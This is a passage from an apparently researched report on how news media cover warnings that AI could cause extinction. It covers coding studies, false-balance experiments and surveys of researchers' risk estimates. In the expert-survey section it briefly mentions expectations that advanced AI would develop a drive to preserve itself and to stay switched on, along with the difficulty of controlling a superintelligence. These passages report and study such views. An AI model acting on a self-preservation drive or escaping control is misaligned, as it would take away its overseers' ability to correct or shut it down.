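The studies also don't report how often journalists pair a catastrophe warning with someone who disputes it. Vicsek and colleagues found that about half of the articles in their sample, perhaps somewhat more, mentioned both costs and benefits. But a reporter can praise a program's speed and criticize its errors without quoting two people who disagree. Zai and colleagues recorded each speaker's position, so their data could show such pairs, but they reported totals for each kind of speaker instead. Eric Merkley found few sham debates in news coverage of ten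 other issues, and apparently nobody has repeated his count for AI.

A warning and a dismissal can also appear days apart in the same newspaper. On 18 February 2023, the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published an opinion article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later, it published one whose title means roughly "AI scares hide the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, co-wrote the second article, but a colleague coded it. Regular readers got both views, while a coder who takes one article at a time would record two one-sided pieces.

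### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months on either side of the release by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including those of the BBC, CNN and Fox News. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described. For example, the verb "warn" signals a warning, with a speaker and a topic.

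The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may be because later articles mentioned AI more often, which gave them more chances to receive such a label. But danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and warnings became up to three times as common.

Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. Vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences. Some of these may have hinted at catastrophe, but the researchers did not count extinction separately.

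Newspaper headlines seem to have moved in the same direction. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of anxiety about AI in European and American newspaper headlines. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study using such an index found more coverage and more negative sentiment after ChatGPT's launch.

It is much less clear how coverage changed after May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement appeared. The larger studies combine data from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show whether catastrophe stories surged in the summer of 2023 and then faded. None of the large samples goes beyond October 2024, so they include no coverage of the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or the break-in at Hugging Face, and nothing broadcast in the autumn of 2026.

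### Too alarmed or too promotional

Some critics think the media are obsessed with doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites TIME's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and says doomsday scenarios flooded the media in those months. It also complains that reporters overlook how much two communities shape the discussion of AI risk: the rationalists, who try to reason more clearly, and the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) argues that writers at outlets from Fox News to the New York Times consistently describe AI in a paranoid way.

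Other critics think journalists too readily repeat what AI companies tell them. They can point to Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' 2023 review of 30 studies, which Nielsen quotes as finding "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Those studies can have covered little or no reporting from after ChatGPT's release. But *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a later study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, still found that business themes dominated from 2022 to 2024, with risk and ethics second in Europe and North America.

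How negative coverage seems also depends on what it is compared with. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American articles put more weight on risk, greed and scepticism than those of articles from elsewhere. The paper estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American coverage of AI was less negative than a comparison set of North American articles on other subjects, 41% of which were negative.

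Doom did not dominate written news about AI up to October 2024, but it is easy to see why people believe it did. The free news sites in the sample of Ryazanov and colleagues published 132 articles on AI per month before ChatGPT's release and 842 per month after it. If 37.7% of the earlier articles and 44.8% of the later ones contained language about danger, the number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Readers would notice that sevenfold increase far more easily than a change of seven percentage points. They would also remember the TIME cover, which a content analysis counts as one item, the same as a short report on a software update.

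Alarm and promotion can also appear in the same article. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They describe the coverage as a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists take part as well as narrate. All three newspapers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain, which Magalhães thinks serves the interests of big technology companies. Critics could count an article comparing AI to the atom bomb as either scaremongering or free advertising for a very powerful product.

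### The missing broadcasts

Some of these samples include broadcasters' websites, but none include their programmes. Ryazanov and colleagues, for example, included text from the BBC, CNN and Fox News sites but excluded links to video and audio. This is a serious gap for the study of adversarial formats, because television producers have stronger reasons than newspaper editors to stage a clash. Catastrophe warnings may therefore be more common on air than in print, and opponents may answer them more often, but the newspaper figures can't show whether either is true.

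A few researchers have gone beyond newspapers and websites. A small early thesis study by Obozintsev coded one cable news network and three newspapers, and some work examines how Turkish television channels present AI. The most useful study for understanding catastrophe warnings examines a podcast.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. Of the 1,943 conclusions they found, 209, or about 11%, concerned existential risk. Guests were pessimistic in 106 of these, optimistic in 87 and neutral in 16. A regular listener would therefore hear the two sides almost equally often, though mostly in different episodes. The figures count conclusions rather than guests or minutes, so one guest could supply several.

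When the models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers on the podcast, they classified 82% of the pairs on existential risk as contradictory, against 37% of the pairs on jobs. The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In another episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. A producer could easily present the two as opponents, but viewers would need several minutes to learn what they disagree about.

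### How to code a broadcast

A broadcast study would need to record how the speakers interact as well as what they discuss. The natural unit of analysis is the segment, one continuous treatment of a subject within a programme. The table sets out a possible coding scheme and applies it to the segment that the imaginary viewer Ruth watched, assuming that each guest spoke for three minutes and nobody was rude.

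| Feature | What the coder records | Ruth's segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Whether anyone says AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and whether a guest, the host or a clip delivers it | Yes, from a guest |
| Format | Staged debate, two-guest segment, panel, hostile interview, sympathetic interview or documentary | Two-guest segment |
| Speakers | Employer, field and position on catastrophe, each coded separately | A researcher who warns, a professor who dismisses |
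| Reply | Whether an opponent disputes the mechanism or the odds, attacks the speaker, or turns to another harm | Calls it science fiction, mentions the researcher's shares |
| Time | Seconds for each speaker, and who speaks last | 180 each, professor last |
| Manner | Interruptions, insults, raised voices, close-ups | Polite |
| Expert opinion | Any weight-of-evidence statement, meaning a sentence or figure that tells the audience where most experts or most of the evidence stand | None |
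| Packaging | Title, captions and the clips that the programme posts online | Caption: "Will AI kill us all?" |

The scheme has no box for false balance, because coders can't detect it by timing the speakers any more than by counting them.

Finding the segments would take the most work. If catastrophe made up 3% of AI segments, roughly its share of AI articles, a researcher would have to go through nearly 7,000 segments to find 200 examples. Software could do most of the searching. Rothschild and Watts have measured which topics American television news covers and the language it uses, so large-scale analysis is feasible. A search of transcripts for words like "extinction" and "superintelligence" would produce candidates, and coders could check a random sample of the rest for warnings the search missed.

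People would still have to judge who is arguing what. When Zai and colleagues compared automated analysis with their hand coding, politicians were the leading voices in the automated results, at 32.8% of the total, but made up only 3.2% in the hand coding. The software had counted people who were the subjects of sentences, whether or not they offered any view of AI. On television, it could also count an absent executive as a voice in the debate because both guests keep mentioning them.

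At least two people should independently code some of the same segments. Vicsek and colleagues checked their coders with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and generally scored above 0.80. Coders will probably reach that level for speaking time and format, but they may well struggle to agree on whether a facial expression is hostile.

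The sample should run from before May 2023 through the autumn of 2026 and include both ordinary weeks and the weeks after big events. It should also include AI segments with no warning in them, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether producers stage more fights over extinction than over jobs. Each segment needs an audience estimate that counts people who saw only the clip, since a quarrel that millions watch matters more than a careful interview that few people see.

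## How two opposed experts change the picture of expert opinion

People who see two experts disagree tend to conclude that experts in general disagree, even when a table shows them that nearly all experts are on one side. Researchers have found this effect with film reviews, economics, climate change and vaccines. It is usually modest, and telling people where most experts stand can more than offset it. None of the experiments concerned AI, so the effect may differ in debates about whether AI could cause extinction.

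### Ten films and their critics

The obvious remedy for false balance is to tell the audience how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. He gave all participants an exact count of the experts on each side and also showed some of them one comment from each side. If participants relied on the count, the comments would have made no difference.

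Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, told The Narwhal in *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows* that he had climate change in mind when he started. He used films and economics instead, partly because he could get real counts of expert opinion for both.

In the film experiment, Americans recruited online read about ten films from 2013, with the titles and names removed. For each film, a table gave the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews by professional critics. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were divided over the other five. Participants estimated each film's score, from 0 to 100, on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. Some saw only the table, while others also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review, labeled as such.

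Koehler ran the experiment three times, with about 100 people in each group. Each time, people who read the clashing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the films that critics liked and the films that divided them than people who saw only the table. The effects, measured by Cohen's *d* as in the hostility experiments, were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw only the table would separate the films better about 58% of the time with a *d* of 0.29 and about 66% of the time with a *d* of 0.59, compared with 50% if the excerpts had no effect.

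The differences look even smaller in points. In the first run, people who saw only the table put the well-liked films 35.4 points above the others, while people who also read excerpts put them 34.3 points above. In the third run, the gaps were 35.1 and 30.5 points. So the count accounted for most of the gap in both groups, and the excerpts only weakened its effect somewhat.

The third run probably had the largest effect because participants had to rate each excerpt, and therefore read it, before estimating the film's score. Koehler suspects that opposed comments matter more in ordinary news, where they attract more attention than background statistics. That seems likely for television, since a viewer can ignore a percentage in a caption more easily than two people arguing.

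At the end of the third run, Koehler also asked how much critics generally agreed. People who had read clashing excerpts averaged 2.53 on his agreement scale, against 3.63 for people who had seen only the tables. This difference (*d* ≈ 1.1) is far larger than the effect on the scores. Some of the excerpt readers may have been describing the ten pairs of extreme opposites they had just read, rather than critics in general. But people who regularly watch programmes that always book opposing guests are in much the same position.

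Another group in the same run read two excerpts from typical, moderate reviews and perceived more agreement than any other group, with an average of 4.48. Two guests may or may not make experts look divided, depending on whether the producer picks them from the edges of the field or from the middle.

### Economists on taxes and taxis

Koehler's second experiment used questions closer to those in the news. The University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of leading American economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Koehler chose two statements on which the panel largely agreed and two on which it was split.

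| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would clearly hurt low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

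Koehler analysed answers from 393 people. Each saw one statement with its percentages, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side. On the carbon tax, a supporter called the matter "as clear as economics gets", while an opponent dismissed both policies as ineffective.

The comments lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, and made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on these issues to guide government policy. They made little difference to perceived agreement on automation and the minimum wage, where the percentages already showed a split. Someone who accepts that most experts favour a measure may therefore still decide, after hearing one dissenter, that it is too early to act.

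Koehler measured perceived agreement with three questions. The comments had the clearest effect when he asked, in general terms, how much the economists agreed. The effect was weaker when he asked how likely two economists picked at random were to share an opinion, which anyone can work out from the percentages (about 87% for the carbon tax). When he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree, he couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. It seems that people could still read the figures but the comments changed their overall impression, and few viewers of a debate will stop to do the arithmetic.

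Whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments made no difference. On the policy question, people were more willing to rely on the economists when the supporter's comment came before the opponent's (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale). But this was the only one of several tests of order to show any effect, so it may be a fluke.

These results suggest that two opposed guests distort the public's picture of expert opinion most when experts nearly agree. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary widely, so the question may be more like the minimum wage than the carbon tax. If so, a debate about it would distort that picture less than critics of false balance fear.

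### Four explanations

Koehler set out to establish whether the effect exists and did not test his four possible explanations against each other.

People may not take into account how a comment was selected. Koehler cites a 1980 experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel. Similarly, viewers might know that a programme sought out a dissenter and still treat him as representative of the field.

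Seeing one person on each side may also move people's estimates of expert opinion towards an even split. They sort opinion into two categories, for and against, and people who think in two categories tend towards assigning half to each.

Another possible explanation is that conflict itself makes people unsure. Koehler and two colleagues had earlier found that people who read both sides' arguments in a legal case made more accurate predictions than people who read only one side's, but were less confident in them. Uncertain people give less extreme answers, which for the carbon tax means lower estimates of expert agreement.

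Finally, the two comments may dilute the better evidence. If they cancel each other out, they give the reader no useful information, and people often give useful information less weight when it comes with useless information. Koehler thinks this is less likely than the other three explanations, because excerpts from two typical reviews did not blur people's judgements in the same way. But the evidence for this is thin, because in the run he relies on, the group with typical excerpts fell between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

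The explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is the pull towards the midpoint, a producer could book guests in proportion to expert opinion. If people forget how the producer chose the guests, or mistake a staged conflict for real uncertainty in the field, explaining the staging should help.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested both remedies but measured attitudes to vaccination rather than perceived consensus. In three experiments, 887 German students followed a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. They heard voice recordings while the screen showed how many guests were on each side and who was speaking. The discussion made students less willing to get vaccinated. This effect was no smaller with five advocates against one contrarian than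 with three against three, even in the experiment where all six guests spoke.

Explaining false balance beforehand worked better. In two of the experiments, willingness to get vaccinated fell less among students who first read a short general explanation of false balance, which did not say whether the coming discussion was an example. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in how far willingness changed in one experiment and 2% in the other. An answer from the advocate helped more. These results fit better with the idea that viewers overlook how producers choose guests than with the idea that viewers are pulled towards the midpoint. They don't settle the matter, because someone's attitude to a vaccine can change while their view of what doctors believe stays the same.

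### Climate change and vaccines

Koehler's participants had no prior opinions about the films, and few people have strong views on taxi fares, but most adults have already heard arguments about climate change. In three experiments reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found the same kind of distortion on that topic. People who read a contrarian's view of climate change gave lower estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the mainstream view.

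The contrarian's expertise made no difference, although van Antwerpen and colleagues found that people gave a critic's objection less weight when the critic worked in the wrong field. The two findings concern different judgements. A reader might not believe an unqualified critic but still take the critic's presence as a sign that the subject is controversial. A politician or celebrity who scoffs at extinction in a programme about AI could have that effect.

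Rapp thinks people who hear both sides may also choose the more comforting one. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, he imagined someone hearing one speaker say there is nothing to worry about and deciding, "I won't worry". This is a suggestion, not a measured result. If he is right, debates about AI catastrophe favour the sceptic, who is nearly always the more reassuring speaker.

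*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) offers the clearest figures on climate change. In its first experiment, with 714 American participants, some read an invented news article in which scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the planet and contrarian scientists rejected it. On average, these readers estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, compared with 68.9% among people who read no article. Both estimates were far below the true figure of about 97%. The article's effect was barely statistically significant, with a *d* of about 0.24, close to the smaller effects for films. The difference of 5.4 percentage points was also much smaller than the 20-point drop imagined for Ruth, the viewer whose estimate fell from 70% to 50% after one segment.

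Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that argued for a link between vaccines and autism, argued against one, presented both sides, or covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. Statistically, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the association between the two-sided article and lower certainty. This is consistent with coverage changing what people think experts believe, which then changes what they believe themselves. But Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned only the articles, so people's own beliefs could also have shaped their view of experts, with those who had begun to doubt vaccines assuming that doctors doubted them too.

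Corbett and Durfee (2004), in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, gave 209 people versions of a news story about global warming. According to Koehler, adding comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. With 209 people spread over several versions, though, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Koehler found. People were most certain about global warming when the story included scientific context, which Koehler describes as other studies with results opposite to the one in the story. Conflicting evidence can therefore help people rather than confuse them if it shows how one unusual result fits with other research.

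Koehler also describes an experiment by Jensen and Hurley (2012), who gave people pairs of articles that either agreed or disagreed about a scientific controversy. Disagreement made one subject seem more uncertain and another less uncertain, so it won't necessarily increase doubt about a new subject such as AI.

### What a weight-of-evidence statement repairs

Koehler's results suggest that weight-of-evidence statements are weak, because opposed comments distorted people's judgement even when exact counts of expert opinion were on the same page. But Imundo and Rapp found that when people read a weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian's arguments, their estimates of expert agreement did not fall, and in some cases both those estimates and their own belief in climate change rose.

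The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, which helps to show why, some participants read about studies finding 97% agreement before they read the two-sided article. The table gives average perceived consensus.

| | No article | Article with opposed scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| Statement first | Not tested | 86.1% |

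Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helps people who have met a contrarian. That means comparing the two figures in the right-hand column, which differ greatly. Koehler gave everybody the counts and tested whether opposed comments still do harm. Answering that would require both cells in the bottom row, but Cook and colleagues left one empty. If people who read the statement and no article had answered 90%, for example, the article would have done some damage, as in Koehler's experiments, even though people who read both were still much better informed than those who read only the article.

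Koehler's pessimism is therefore justified only if the aim is to remove every effect of a staged disagreement. Imundo and Rapp's comparison is more useful to a broadcaster that has already decided to book two opponents, and it supports including the statement.

The type of statement may also matter. Koehler mentions a study by Kortenkamp and Basten (2015) in which a vague statement that one expert held a minority view only partly repaired the damage. In another study he cites, on vaccines and autism, figures did more to protect people's own beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

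Explaining false balance to people beforehand roughly cancelled its effect. Some of Cook and colleagues' participants first read how the tobacco industry had staged debates to confuse the public about scientific agreement, and then read the false-balance article. Their average estimate of scientific agreement was 70.0%, almost the same as that of people who read no article. People who read both the explanation and the 97% figure averaged 83.9%, and the explanation added nothing to the figure's effect.

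A contrarian who attacks the consensus statement directly may be harder to counter. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a message about the 97% consensus lost its benefit when people also read about a petition rejecting human-caused warming, supposedly signed by 31,000 people with science degrees. They suggest that their own statement still worked because the two-sided article only implied that scientists disagreed, whereas the petition made the disagreement explicit. None of these experiments tested what happens when a guest on a live programme hears the host read out a survey of experts and immediately calls it worthless.

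### From perceived consensus to belief

People can learn what experts think without adopting it. Some psychologists call perceived consensus a "gateway" belief because they expect a change in it to alter people's own beliefs and worries, and then their support for action. The effect on people's own beliefs seems fairly small. The meta-analysis *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pooled the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It found that a single message about expert agreement raised perceived consensus by 0.55, in units much like *d*, but people's own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

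If a fall in perceived consensus lowers belief at the same rate, opposed experts will barely change belief in one sitting. The fall of 0.24 in Cook and colleagues' experiment would reduce belief by about 0.05, which would almost certainly be too small to detect with about 140 people in each group. Readers of the two-sided article did accept human-caused warming slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

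*New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an experiment by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford in which misinformation about climate change lowered perceived consensus, which in turn tended to lower belief and support for action. Small effects might add up over years of coverage, but that is still a guess because these experiments mostly tested a single exposure.

News stories usually mention scientific consensus only in passing, and readers can learn about it without changing their own views. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) took a real news report on how climate change would raise the price of beer and added two sentences about scientific agreement near the end. In their experiment with 1,048 Americans, those sentences raised perceived consensus about as much as a bare statement that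 97% of climate scientists agree. Neither version changed other attitudes to climate change. An earlier pilot with 472 students had found some effect on belief and perceived risk, but the larger study is better evidence.

In *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, Kause and Schmid (2025) told about half of 1,020 Germans that 90% of physicians would recommend a vaccine against an invented disease. They then showed all the participants a contrarian's claims, with or without a reply. The statement about physicians raised the average estimate of their support from 66% to 74% (*d* = 0.33), but it did not reliably make the contrarian less convincing or increase people's willingness to get vaccinated.

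Kause and Schmid asked participants what share of physicians would recommend the vaccine, and only 55% of those who had seen the 90% figure repeated it. When the researchers kept only these people in that group, the statement seemed to help, especially with willingness to get vaccinated. This is weak evidence, because people who repeat a figure correctly are probably more attentive and more trusting than average, so comparing them with an unfiltered group isn't a fair test. Some of the other 45% may also have remembered the figure but not believed it, since the question asked for their opinion.

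The opposite worry is that people who do repeat the figure are only trying to please the researchers. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* uses data from 6,301 Americans and 7,000 people in 27 countries to argue that consensus messages do correct misperceptions. Still, correcting people's estimates of what experts think is a more modest achievement than changing their own views.

### Short texts and quick answers

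Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading a few paragraphs. Koehler's expert comments were a sentence or two long, and he expects a video of two experts debating to distort judgement more. But an hour-long debate could also distort it less, because one side may turn out to have much better arguments and viewers may notice. Two short comments give readers little basis for comparing the arguments.

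His participants were Americans who earned 25 cents for a task that, in the film experiment, took about five minutes. He excluded people who failed an attention check, which is normal, but also people whose scores barely differed between the well-liked films and the others, which is very close to the result he was measuring. If the clashing excerpts had confused some people enough to get them excluded, the real effect would be larger than he reported.

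Koehler deliberately avoided subjects that people feel strongly about. Cook and colleagues chose such a subject, and found that the two-sided article lowered perceived consensus most among strong supporters of free markets, who already tend to be more doubtful about climate change. Attitudes to AI don't yet divide as clearly by ideology, so it is hard to say which viewers a debate about extinction would affect most.

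Participants in these experiments also answered questions within minutes, so the results may overstate how well weight-of-evidence statements work. Rapp, who also studies memory, notes that people tend to believe what they can easily recall, including a false claim they have heard once before. A month after a debate, a viewer may remember the professor who laughed at the idea of extinction much better than the percentage the host read out.

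## What AI experts believe, and when balance is false

AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. In the best-known survey, individual estimates of the risk ranged from 0% to 100%. Booking two opposed guests can therefore be fair or create false balance, depending on which claim about AI they debate.

### The 2023 survey

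The usual reference point is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One wording of a question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 of them answered it. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

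The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the last researcher said 99%. The mean is 16.2%, mostly because of that last researcher. The real answers were about as lopsided. The middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how worried the more worried researchers are. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

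Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

Only 15% of those invited responded, so people who fear AI may also have been overrepresented. Katja Grace, who led the survey for AI Impacts, replied in the group's *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners inflated the result, but it also means that some of these experts had hardly considered the question before answering.

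The figures are less precise than they look. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that in the previous year's survey, the median was 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. The narrower outcome should not be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but 5% and 10% may just be round numbers for much the same vague opinion.

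### What newer surveys add

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of their policy preferences, not their estimates of p(doom). A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can reasonably want to slow development, and so can one who dismisses that risk but worries about cyberattacks.

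The best source for recent probabilities is a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure is 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

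Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous such a system would be but give very different overall risk estimates, because only one expects it to exist soon. A presenter who asks "Will AI kill us all?" is unlikely to discover that they disagree about timing.

The panel's question also isn't about extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Definitions matter even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning in between. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if governments and companies take no new precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible,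 such as democracy. False information was one of the 18 risks, at 12.8%. Most viewers would therefore misunderstand a guest who quoted the study, correctly, as finding that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years.

### Who counts as an expert

The median estimate depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, and their medians differed by a factor of about eight. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed 59 attendees, leading figures in that field and in AI safety, and got a far higher figure.

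| People asked | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The outcomes differ slightly, but not enough to explain a range from 0.38% to 25%. There are reasons to trust and to doubt each group. Superforecasters are good at predicting events within a few years, which may not help with an event that has never happened. AI researchers know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues say, are not forecasting experts. Kestin and Soares point out that researchers may give higher estimates because they know how hard the technical problems are, or lower ones because people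 who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building it for a living. Safety specialists have thought about the question most, but many entered the field because they were already worried.

Other professions also have relevant expertise. Security officials, for example, may be better than programmers at judging whether governments would restrain a dangerous system, because that depends on states as much as on software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that a sizeable minority of that group fear a future that humans no longer control.

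Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. They fell into two camps. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that we can always turn it off. Those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

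The camps' views overlap. Of all respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Reading about AI safety may make experts more worried, or worried experts may be more likely to read about it. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those who replied were safety researchers, so the comparisons between professions are rough.

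Survey results depend on how the question is put as well as who answers. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without offering a list. Only 3% gave priority to existential risks. In the same survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). These answers are compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can believe that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, since it is already here. The UCL survey dates from the summer of 2024 and had a response rate of only 4%.

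### Splitting the difference

Imagine a segment in which one guest puts the chance of extinction at 95% and the other puts it at 0.1%. Real guests can be further apart. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. A viewer who knows nothing else might split the difference:

(95% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 47.55%

That is more than nine times the median in the 2023 survey and almost three times the mean.

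The midpoint depends almost entirely on the other guest's estimate. If the sceptic said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would still be about 48%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50%. If Irving replaced her, the midpoint would drop to 25%.

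A statistician might average the odds instead. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a probability of about 12%. So the same two guests' estimates can average to 48% or 12%, depending on the method, and neither average includes any other expert's view.

Nobody seems to have tested whether viewers of AI debates settle on a position midway between the two sides. Koehler's participants changed their judgments only slightly when they read opposed comments, but they also had exact counts of expert opinion, which television viewers rarely get.

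A segment can mislead just as badly by making the risk seem too small. Suppose a calm, eminent sceptic calls the idea science fiction and convinces the viewer that the risk is 0.1%. The median researcher's estimate is 5%, which is 50 times as high. The viewer would also not know that at least 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more. A sceptic interviewed alone could easily leave the same impression.

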